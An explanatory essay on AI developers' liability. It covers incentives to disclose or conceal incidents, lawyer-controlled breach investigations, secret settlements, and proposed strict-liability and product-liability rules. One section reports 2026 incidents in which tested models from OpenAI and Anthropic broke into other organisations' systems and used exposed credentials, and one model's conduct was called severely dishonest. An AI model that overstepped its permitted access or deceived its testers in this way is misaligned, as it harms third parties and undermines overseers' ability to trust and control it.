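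Thousands of Avandia patients sued GSK, which paid to settle many of the claims. In 2012 GSK also pleaded guilty to federal charges, including failing to report Avandia safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and agreed to pay $3 billion in a settlement that covered several drugs. GSK was convicted for withholding some of its data after publishing other data had helped to bring on the private lawsuits.

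The drug's risk was less clear than the 2007 result suggested. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. Disclosure was still valuable, because outsiders could check the evidence and force a better look at it. But GSK lost sales and faced lawsuits over a danger that regulators later thought less certain. A company that publishes its data risks false alarms as well as true ones, while patients and their doctors get most of the benefit.

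Protecting sales would have been enough reason for GSK to hide bad results, so the case does not isolate the effect of liability. It is also weak evidence on whether disclosure reduces testing, because the FDA requires trials before a company can sell a drug, so a public register could discourage only the optional ones. AI developers face no comparable requirement for most of their tests.

### When silence is cheaper

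The choice can be put as simple arithmetic. A developer discovers an incident in which its model has caused a total loss of L. Victims have a chance q of winning if the developer stays silent and a higher chance r if it reports. There is a chance c that the incident comes out anyway, in which case victims win with chance r and the developer pays an extra sum P for having hidden it. Reporting costs the developer rL on average, and silence costs (1 − c)qL + c(rL + P). Reporting is therefore cheaper when

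(1 − c)(r − q)L < cP

Suppose that L is $100 million and that a report would raise the victims' chances from 30 to 90 percent. If the extra sum is a $1 million fine, the developer saves money by staying silent unless it is more than 98 percent sure that the story will come out. If a jury would add $200 million in punitive damages for the concealment, a 24 percent chance of exposure is enough to make reporting cheaper. This calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which may matter a good deal. It does suggest that large awards for concealment can help get companies to report, even though they look like a windfall for the plaintiffs who receive them.

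### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave estimates that nobody outside the company could have produced. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to the chatbot. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 150,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, that its detectors flag some harmless ones, and that the estimates could change materially.

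By the calculation above, OpenAI seemed to risk little by staying silent, since the chance of anyone else measuring this was close to zero. It published anyway, but the post was mostly good news. OpenAI said that its updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards, and that clinicians had found 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o gave in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Adam Raine's parents had also sued two months earlier, so the public already suspected a problem. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts disclosure in roughly these conditions, when the news is better than people would otherwise assume.

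The numbers could still help a plaintiff. They make it hard for OpenAI to call later injuries of this kind unforeseeable, and the comparison with GPT-4o suggests that a safer design was possible. (US courts often exclude evidence of a later fix when a plaintiff offers it as proof of earlier carelessness.)

Seven more suits were filed on November 6, ten days after the post. The Express Tribune's *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (2025) reported that one came from the parents of Zane Shamblin, who had died by suicide in July at age 23. Lawyers usually need longer than ten days to prepare such a case, so the figures probably did not prompt the suits.

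Other documents provide clearer examples of plaintiffs using OpenAI's disclosures. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, that also included scores for the older GPT-4o. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports that the Raines' lawyers used these scores, which were 100 percent for recognising self-harm content in single prompts but 73.5 percent in longer exchanges. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public admission that GPT-4o tended to be overly supportive.

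Neither document was essential to the case, because both plaintiffs could also cite the chatbot's output. A candid system card therefore adds less to the developer's legal risk than it would if the harm were hard to trace.

### Subpoenas after the 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had little chance of keeping the break-in secret. According to the attorneys general who later took up the matter, Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

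In an August 3 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fifteen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including internal reviews of the incident and staff complaints about safeguards, and warned that a court could penalise it for losing evidence (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI's own post helped them decide what to request, since they took the wording of several categories from it, such as its mention of cases in which models had found and used exposed credentials on other services.

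They also asked OpenAI to stop running security evaluations of that kind until it could show that it would run them responsibly. The request may well have been sensible, given what had happened, but it gives a developer another reason not to report the next incident, since it might lose a testing programme by doing so.

Alabama went further three weeks later. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an investigation under the state's consumer-protection laws. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the incident partly by referring to OpenAI's post and demands all documents about the testing that led to it. It also orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. These demands could make staff more careful about what they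 write down, even though the fifteen attorneys general had told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers.

California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware's justice department did too, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI's candour does not explain all of this. The August letter relied heavily on press reports with unnamed sources, and several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The attorneys general would probably have investigated OpenAI even if it had stayed silent, and they would probably have been angrier.

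On July 30, Anthropic also reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It then agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents. Anthropic said METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that its employees could share confidential information.

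On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed a separate incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's analysis, published in October as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Under US evidence rules, a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it, and this one could help persuade a jury.

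Still, candour was fairly easy in this case, because the institute had already made the incident public and said that no harm resulted, which leaves little to sue for. It also accepted part of the responsibility. The Record quotes its view that its own choices in designing the test had "to some degree" enabled what happened. The July 30 report is better evidence that a developer will sometimes disclose despite legal risk, because Anthropic itself came forward about access to other people's systems. But OpenAI's incident was already news, so concealment would have looked worse than usual if it had been discovered. Incidents of this kind are also the subject of the four nonprofits' suit, in which Anthropic is now a defendant.

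### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that limit the largest developers' discretion over whether to report what they find. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

The California, New York and Illinois laws use much the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before they deploy a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days, but the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if people are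 in imminent danger. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent firm.

The laws are designed for disasters, and Davis Wright Tremaine puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. OpenAI's figures on distressed users fall outside that threshold, so publishing them would remain voluntary. California probably didn't require the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported either, since the state's definition of a critical incident depends mainly on death, injury or catastrophic risk.

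Some of what developers report stays confidential. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the public cannot use the state's public-records law to obtain incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, or reports from employees. Illinois also exempts some information from its Freedom of Information Act, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

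The Illinois law also gives injured people no right to sue over a violation. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But someone suing for negligence can still use what a developer has published. Whether they could also use the confidential reports is less certain. An exemption from a public-records law normally limits only what an agency must release on request, so it would not usually stop a plaintiff from requesting the developer's own copy in discovery. A court might well order the developer to produce it, unless a legislature adopts one of the proposals to bar such reports from court.

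Keeping a developer's reports confidential mainly helps plaintiffs who already know whom to sue. If a developer tells an Illinois agency that criminals used its model to empty bank accounts, the agency can press the developer to fix the safeguards. The developer has less to fear from reporting because the account holders do not hear about it, but that also means they may never learn that they have a claim.

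## After an incident: lawyer-led investigations and confidential settlements

When a product hurts people, the company has to find out what went wrong just as it starts to expect lawsuits. Its lawyers therefore often take charge of the investigation and try to keep the findings out of court. Many of the claims that follow end in a settlement, and the company may pay partly for the victim's silence. Both practices have respectable purposes, but they can stop engineers, other companies and other victims from learning about the danger.

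### How lawyers run a data-breach investigation

The best evidence on lawyer-led investigations comes from data breaches. Legal privilege, which covers legal advice and preparation for lawsuits, can extend to reports from outside experts a lawyer hires. It does not cover the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can usually still obtain the computer logs, but they lose the expert's account of what the logs mean.

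Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe how the response to a breach tends to go:

1. The company rings the hotline on its cyber-insurance policy, which often goes straight to a law firm.
2. The law firm hires a forensic firm under a three-way contract, which says that the work supports legal advice. Many lawyers prefer investigators who have never worked for the company, because courts are more likely to treat an existing supplier's work as ordinary business. The newcomers then have to learn the network while an attacker may still be inside it.
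3. The lawyers control who talks to whom. They limit the important discussions to a few senior people, so the employees who know the systems best may join a call, answer a question and be asked to leave.
4. The forensic firm gives its findings aloud or in a few bare slides. If it does write a report, the lawyers edit it and often take out the recommendations.
5. Insurers, regulators and business partners get a phone call. One insurance broker said that lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them take screenshots.

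Recommendations are removed because they can be used against the client. One lawyer imagined a forensic firm that lists nine fixes and a client that makes three of them. If hackers later get in through one of the other six gaps, the list proves that the client knew about it. A developer that records a model's failures and fixes only some of them faces the same problem.

Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always asked for a written report, and about half said they normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures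 are the least documented.

The investigators thought this made the next breach more likely. An engineer with no written findings cannot check months later which gaps are still open, and has little to show a manager who controls the budget. Some advice is also impossible to give by phone, and one investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 internet addresses that a client might need to block.

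### The court rulings behind the practice

In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million customers of Capital One, a US bank. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the theft, and together they hired Mandiant, a forensic firm, to work under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant reported which defences had failed and what to fix. The law firm passed the report to the bank's legal department and board, and dozens of technical employees also received it.

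When customers sued, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report. The bank had not shown that the report would have looked different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The court also cited how many people had received the report and Mandiant's work for the bank before the breach.

Other courts have weighed similar details. In a 2021 case against the convenience store chain Rutter's, the investigators' work alongside the company's computer staff weakened its claim of privilege. The same year, the law firm Clark Hill lost its claim of privilege over a report that contained security advice and that it had shared with its own technicians and the FBI. The credit-reporting company Experian kept its report out of court in 2017. Its lawyers had received the report first and given the company's response team only a redacted copy.

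These rulings give companies a reason to commission less useful reports, because a court is more likely to protect a document from disclosure if few engineers have read it and it makes no recommendations. After the Capital One decision, the share of one lawyer's cases that had a written report fell from about three-quarters to less than a quarter.

After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target got around the problem by running two investigations, one for the payment-card companies and one for its lawyers. The court protected the second from disclosure. None of the lawyers interviewed recommended this approach, mostly because of the cost.

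### What the interviews can establish

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove what causes it. They found many of their interviewees through insurers' lists of approved law firms, and they did not speak to companies' in-house general counsel. Nobody measured whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches afterwards. The investigators who examine breaches also have a commercial interest in written recommendations, which several lawyers dismissed as advertising for further work.

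The interviews are convincing on how the practice works because lawyers, investigators and insurers all described it, even though it reflects badly on the lawyers. How much harm it does is less certain. The practice may not even save companies much money, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms exaggerate the risk of being sued because companies hire them for privilege.

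The lawyers' main reply is that early theories are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed a breach on the IT director's hacked computer until timestamps showed the intrusion had begun earlier. An email repeating the first theory could have misled a jury. Staff who expected plaintiffs to read everything might well write even less. Schwarcz and colleagues accept part of this argument. They propose protecting all records of the response, whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specified evidence about the breach.

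The study also gives fairly reassuring evidence that liability does not discourage testing. Courts seldom let companies keep security checks confidential if they were done before a breach. Premera, a US health insurer, could not withhold its 2013 and 2014 technology audits because the court considered them a normal part of business. Yet almost all interviewees thought companies kept making such checks, though lawyers toned down some of the results. One lawyer explained that a check is unlikely to find the flaw that hackers later use, and that better security is worth the risk.

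A frontier developer's pre-release tests would probably count as normal business too, so plaintiffs could usually obtain them. But the developer has less reason to accept this legal risk than a company that checks its own network to protect its own money, because testing whether a model helps criminals mostly protects strangers.

### Daughety and Reinganum's model of secret settlements

A settlement pays a victim sooner than a trial would and removes the risk of losing. In return, the defendant may ask the victim never to discuss the case. *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) analyzes how such confidentiality affects product safety.

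In their model, a company buys a technology without knowing how safe it is and sells a product made with it. Some customers are harmed and complain. Only the company sees all the complaints, so only it learns the true rate of harm. It then either keeps the technology or pays for a replacement that it expects to be of average safety. The company is strictly liable, but victims still have to prove that the product caused their injury. Fewer can do so when settlements are secret, because they cannot learn from each other's cases.

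Suppose that the average chatbot harms 10 percent of its users, that each harm is a loss of $100, and that settling a claim costs the two sides another $50 in legal work. If settlements are open, every victim can prove a case, and each harm costs $150 in total. If they are secret, only 40 percent of victims can, and the average cost falls to $120. A replacement costs $6 per user. The company replaces a chatbot with a harm rate of *h* when

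(*h* − 0.10) × cost per harm > 6

It therefore replaces any chatbot that harms more than 14 percent of users if settlements are open, and more than 15 percent if they are secret. A chatbot that harms 14.5 percent of users stays on sale only if settlements are secret.

The difference is small because customers in the model know they may go unpaid and offer less for the product. The company therefore bears the whole $100, through either compensation or a lower price, and secrecy saves it only legal costs. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that secrecy can even be better when the only people at risk are customers who understand it.

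This result changes when the technology harms bystanders, such as the victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model, because their uncompensated losses do not lower the developer's prices. A company then keeps a dangerous technology for too long even if settlements are open, and for longer still if they are secret.

Secrecy also leaves customers to guess a product's safety from its price. They grow wary of high prices, so the safest products lose the most sales. This lowers the average safety of what people buy even if secrecy doesn't cause any claims to fail. Part of the drop comes from lost sales, because the measure adds up safety over every unit sold. Average safety can even decline over time, most easily when a replacement is expensive compared with what the product is worth to its buyers.

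If secrecy defeats few claims, a company should be willing to pay an outside auditor to prove that it hides nothing, because the proof would win back wary customers. Daughety and Reinganum noticed few companies, if any, doing so. Either secrecy defeats many claims or, as they suggest, most customers did not know how common secrecy was. They cite 1988 *Washington Post* reporting on secret settlements over the placement of General Motors' fuel tanks and over Zomax, a painkiller.

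### What victims gain from keeping quiet

Confidentiality can increase what a victim receives. In *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, Daughety and Reinganum (2002) point out that an early plaintiff can charge the defendant for controlling what later plaintiffs learn.

Suppose a second victim has lost $1 million and would have a 90 percent chance of winning after seeing the first victim's evidence, but only 30 percent without it. The first victim's silence is worth $600,000 to the company. If the company and the first victim split that evenly, the first victim receives an extra $300,000 and the second loses $600,000 on average. The company then pays the two victims an average of $300,000 less in total for the harm it did.

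Some other reasons for secrecy are not financial. A family may not want a dead child's private messages made public, and some defendants will settle only if the terms stay secret.

Lawyers' professional rules set one limit on secrecy in settlements. According to Trial Magazine, which is published for plaintiffs' lawyers, the American Bar Association's ethics committee says that a lawyer generally may not accept a settlement that would stop the lawyer from using what the case revealed in later suits against the same defendant. A lawyer who represents many families can therefore use some of what they learn in one case in the next, even when settlements bar the families from speaking. Some states also have "sunshine" laws that restrict secrecy about dangers to public health and safety.

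### The Character.AI settlements

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. ABC17 News reported that a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed she had settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) described the deal as a mediated settlement in principle. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

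The public learned who had settled and which cases were over, but the terms were not available when the settlements were first reported. Nearly a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on young people's safety.

Garcia's lawsuit had been public for more than a year, so the settlements did not hide the alleged danger. Later families who have their children's chat logs can also link the chatbot to the child without Garcia's evidence. But they lose whatever a trial would have revealed about the companies' conduct, such as what staff knew and how many other users had similar conversations, and families suing for negligence are likely to need that evidence. By Daughety and Reinganum's reasoning, these settlements probably did less damage to safety than a secret settlement over an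 unknown danger would have.

The families had good reason to settle early. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A family that had waited for a verdict might have been able to collect only from Google, and would first have had to prove that Google was responsible for another company's chatbot.

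A public trial can come before confidential settlements. In June 2026 Google's YouTube reached a confidential settlement with a 15-year-old who said social media had harmed his mental health. CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026) noted that this came three months after an unprecedented verdict in a similar case. Secrecy harms other victims less after a public trial, since they can use what came out there.

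### Incident reports at AI developers

There is no public evidence that frontier developers' lawyers already limit incident reports the way breach lawyers do. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on cybersecurity and find it "easy to imagine" that greater liability would lead insurers to bring in lawyers and demand symbolic safeguards without making AI systems much safer. They add that the law does not require companies to report many AI incidents, so outsiders would struggle to notice if this happened.

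The public record of 2026 is mild evidence to the contrary. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of models breaking into other organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic let METR examine transcripts. But a company that publishes an account may also have a much fuller internal one that its lawyers control, or may have received advice that nobody wrote down. The closest known example is still the District of Columbia court's finding that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit their findings, and that research was about teenagers' mental health, not AI.

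It could also help that developers, unlike most breached companies, can investigate an incident with their own engineers and need written findings to change the next model. A court that followed the Capital One ruling would probably treat such a review as ordinary business, so a developer could not count on privilege to protect it. Its lawyers might then ask for less in writing, as the breach lawyers did.

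*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers instead encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that the industry build a shared database of incidents. It also recommends that governments make disclosure of severe incidents mandatory. The breach interviews suggest that insurers can get such reports if they insist. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the forensic report, and the company and its lawyer handed it over.

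## Making claims easier to win: strict liability, presumptions and hindsight

When a developer holds most of the evidence about its own conduct, one response is to change what victims have to prove. Legislators and scholars have suggested several ways, but each still leaves the victim something to prove, and a developer can gain by making that proof harder to obtain.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

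In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states to adopt. The bill would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, so a developer would owe damages for any catastrophe its model caused, however careful it had been. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption to critical infrastructure. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence.

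Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm and that the harm was large enough. The bill adds up deaths and injuries over any twelve months, so a hundred separate suicides in a year could qualify. But each family's claim would depend on how many other deaths the court counted, and the developer holds the chat logs that could link them. A developer that studied how often its users died by suicide might supply the evidence needed to reach that total.

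A separate clause in the bill makes developers that publish a model's weights liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. The general rule has no foreseeability requirement or time limit. A court might read the clause as an extra duty or as an exception to the general rule. If it is an exception, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a model, which already makes harm harder to trace.

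### Treating models as products

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, covers smaller harms too. It would classify frontier models as products, making developers liable for defects in them. Ramakrishnan points out that one of the main tests for a defective design weighs the design's risks against its benefits, which comes close to negligence, even though people often call product liability strict.

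Under the companion bill, courts would consider whether the developer's testing was thorough and independent enough. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume the missing records would have hurt the developer's case (an "adverse inference").

This improves victims' chances of winning compensation from a developer that never tested. Those better chances made testing worthwhile in the earlier $2 million example, and they give developers more reason to look for flaws. The effect may be modest, because the inference is optional and a report that reveals a flaw would still be damaging. A developer could also run many tests that it expected its model to pass, although the bill's requirement for independent testers makes that harder.

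Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide. According to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a plaintiff could win by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. The bill would also let a court infer in some cases that a design defect caused the harm.

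According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the law would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, regardless of when the harm or conduct took place. For past harm, this compensates victims but provides almost no deterrence, since a law passed in 2027 can't change how much care developers took in 2024. The institute's product bill also applies to older models, but only for harm that happens after it takes effect, so a developer could still avoid liability by fixing or withdrawing an old model.

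### The European Union's presumptions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies market after December 9, 2026. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

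The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect and its causal link to the damage. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

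The disclosure order covers only evidence the company has. A developer that never ran a test has no results to hand over, so it probably avoids the presumption that follows a refusal to disclose. The presumption for technical complexity is more useful against such a developer because it does not depend on the company's files.

### Prospects in Congress

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, including people who never used the model, such as patients of a hospital that an AI agent has hacked. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic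 AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan will also push for independent experts to evaluate leading models. The two ideas complement each other, because a developer that has to let outsiders test its model cannot avoid bad results by declining to test. Both would probably need either the signature of President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

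Liability has more Republican support than most AI regulation. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. A draft bill that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would allow negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims against developers, including for financial and psychological harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the administration as embracing liability to enforce AI safety, and expects conflict over who will pay.

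### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make carelessness easier to prove. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user's suicide or confirming a psychotic user's delusions, he thinks that behaviour should be enough to get the case to a jury, which could find the developer careless without further evidence about its procedures. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable care. In a stronger version of the proposal, it would have to prove this.

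He suggests two definitions of a malfunction. One covers conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or others. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis from a model would probably meet neither definition.

One of his reasons is that even plaintiffs who obtain the right documents may struggle to find expert witnesses willing to explain them to a jury. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent groups that test models, and some of these founders may still hold shares in those companies. The groups also rely on the developers for access.

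The rule would probably encourage testing, because a developer that had never looked for the problem would find it hard to defend itself. It wouldn't help people who lose only money, since negligence law often gives them no claim. Ramakrishnan therefore also proposes that developers owe a duty to take care not to release models that commit fraud. He cites a 2023 case, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who defrauded them.

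| Rule | What the victim still has to prove | What happens if the developer never tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness and causation | The victim has to show what a test would have found |
| Malfunction rule | Clearly flawed behaviour and causation | The jury may infer carelessness anyway |
| Institute's product bill | A defect and causation | The court may assume the worst about missing records |
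| EU directive | A defect and causation, either of which the court may presume | The developer has no test results to disclose |
| Institute's catastrophe bill | Causation and the scale of the harm | Nothing changes, because care is irrelevant |

### Weil's case for strict liability and Ramakrishnan's replies

Weil thinks negligence law cannot handle cases where a careful developer's model does something nobody could foresee. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil attributes some failures to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". No court can name a precaution the developer should have taken, so the victims lose. The developer can then ignore this risk when it decides how many models to build and how widely to release them, as did the company that launched its chatbot in too many markets.

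Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better safety methods. Negligence law requires only established methods, so a developer gains little in court by going beyond them.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case, which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts don't question a driver who takes the scenic route, because social norms allow people to drive for pleasure, but no such norm covers releasing a model that might do something dangerous and unpredictable. He doubts that a jury would accept unpredictability as an excuse.

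The Wyeth standard is hard to meet, though. A chatbot that injures a few users and helps millions is not too harmful for anyone to use, even if a smaller release would have been better. Weil therefore seems right that negligence will rarely limit how much a developer does. Ramakrishnan is more convincing about flagrant misbehaviour, such as a model urging a child to commit suicide. Few judges would keep such a case from a jury.

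Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that developers collect only part of the benefit their models provide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers a million questions a year about safe doses of common medicines. The answers are worth $3 million to users and lead to $1 million of harm, so society gains $2 million. The developer collects only $500,000 of the benefit. Under strict liability it pays for all the harm and loses $500,000, so it trains the chatbot to refuse. Under negligence it owes nothing if answering is reasonable, so it lets the chatbot answer.

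Weil proposes subsidising whatever benefits other people. He says that letting developers avoid paying for harm is also a subsidy, and a badly targeted one. But a general grant would not help in this example, because the developer would keep the grant and still refuse to answer. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could manage that. His argument is stronger than Weil's here, at least for information that is usually useful and occasionally deadly.

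A narrower rule could impose strict liability only for unusually dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan finds the boundary hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify. The case is less clear for a model that finds flaws in complicated code, since defenders need that skill too. The institute's catastrophe bill largely avoids the problem by basing liability on the size of the harm. Ramakrishnan also objects to strict liability for harm that would bankrupt the developer, because he thinks negligence gives a better incentive in those cases.

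### Liability for dangers nobody knew about

Weil's point about unpredictable behaviour belongs to an older debate over product safety. Under hindsight liability, a court judges a product by what people know at the time of the trial. A state-of-the-art defence excuses the company if nobody could have discovered the danger when it sold the product. The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar examined the choice between these rules in a 1998 article, *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* Much depends on whether research could have revealed the danger, as a simple model with invented figures shows.

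Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a new model has a danger nobody has yet described, which will cause $200 million of harm. A $5 million research programme has an even chance of finding the danger if it exists, and a $20 million fix would then remove it. Without research, the expected harm is $20 million. With research, the expected total cost is

5 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 200) = $16 million

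so the research is worth doing. Under hindsight liability the developer pays for all the harm, and it does the research because 16 is less than 20. If the law excuses any danger that nobody had found, the developer pays nothing when it does no research. Research would cost it $6 million on average, including the fix, so it stays ignorant and leaves victims with the whole $20 million.

If no research could have found the danger, hindsight liability adds $20 million to the cost of the launch without making the model safer. In this example, the research is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 28 percent chance of finding the danger. Below that, liability still compensates victims and stops launches that are worth less than the harm they do. But it also stops some launches whose benefits go mostly to other people, as with the medicine questions.

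The effect of the defence therefore depends on its wording. A law could excuse only the dangers that a sensible research programme would have missed. If courts applied it accurately, developers would do the research, and only victims of undiscoverable dangers would go uncompensated. But where nobody had done the research, courts would have to guess what it would have found. A defence based on what the industry actually knew would be easier to apply but worse for safety. A handful of frontier developers produce much of that knowledge, so they could keep the defence available by not investigating.

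The institute's catastrophe bill has no state-of-the-art defence, and a developer could not excuse itself by saying the model acted unexpectedly. The institute's product bill judges a developer by the state of the art at the time, but a developer that met that standard could still lose if its testing or controls fell short of the bill's list. The EU directive has a defence for defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not reveal at the time, though member states can limit it.

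### What plaintiffs uncover when they have to prove fault

Making fault irrelevant may also reduce what the public learns, because plaintiffs who can win without proving fault have less reason to investigate. Legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that this is a reason to prefer negligence. Ramakrishnan explains that plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness dig up warnings the company ignored and precautions it rejected, then publicise them. The publicity hurts the company's reputation, and several studies have found that reputational harm deters companies more than damages do. The publicity can also prompt regulators to act.

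Reynolds's 2016 study of lawyers' role in car recalls supports some of this. He argued that lawyers investigated partly because the legal test for a defective design required them to compare a car's risks with its benefits, which usually requires an engineer. Under a test based only on whether the car was as safe as buyers expected, they may not need one. The comparison with AI is imperfect because no agency has a general power to recall AI models.

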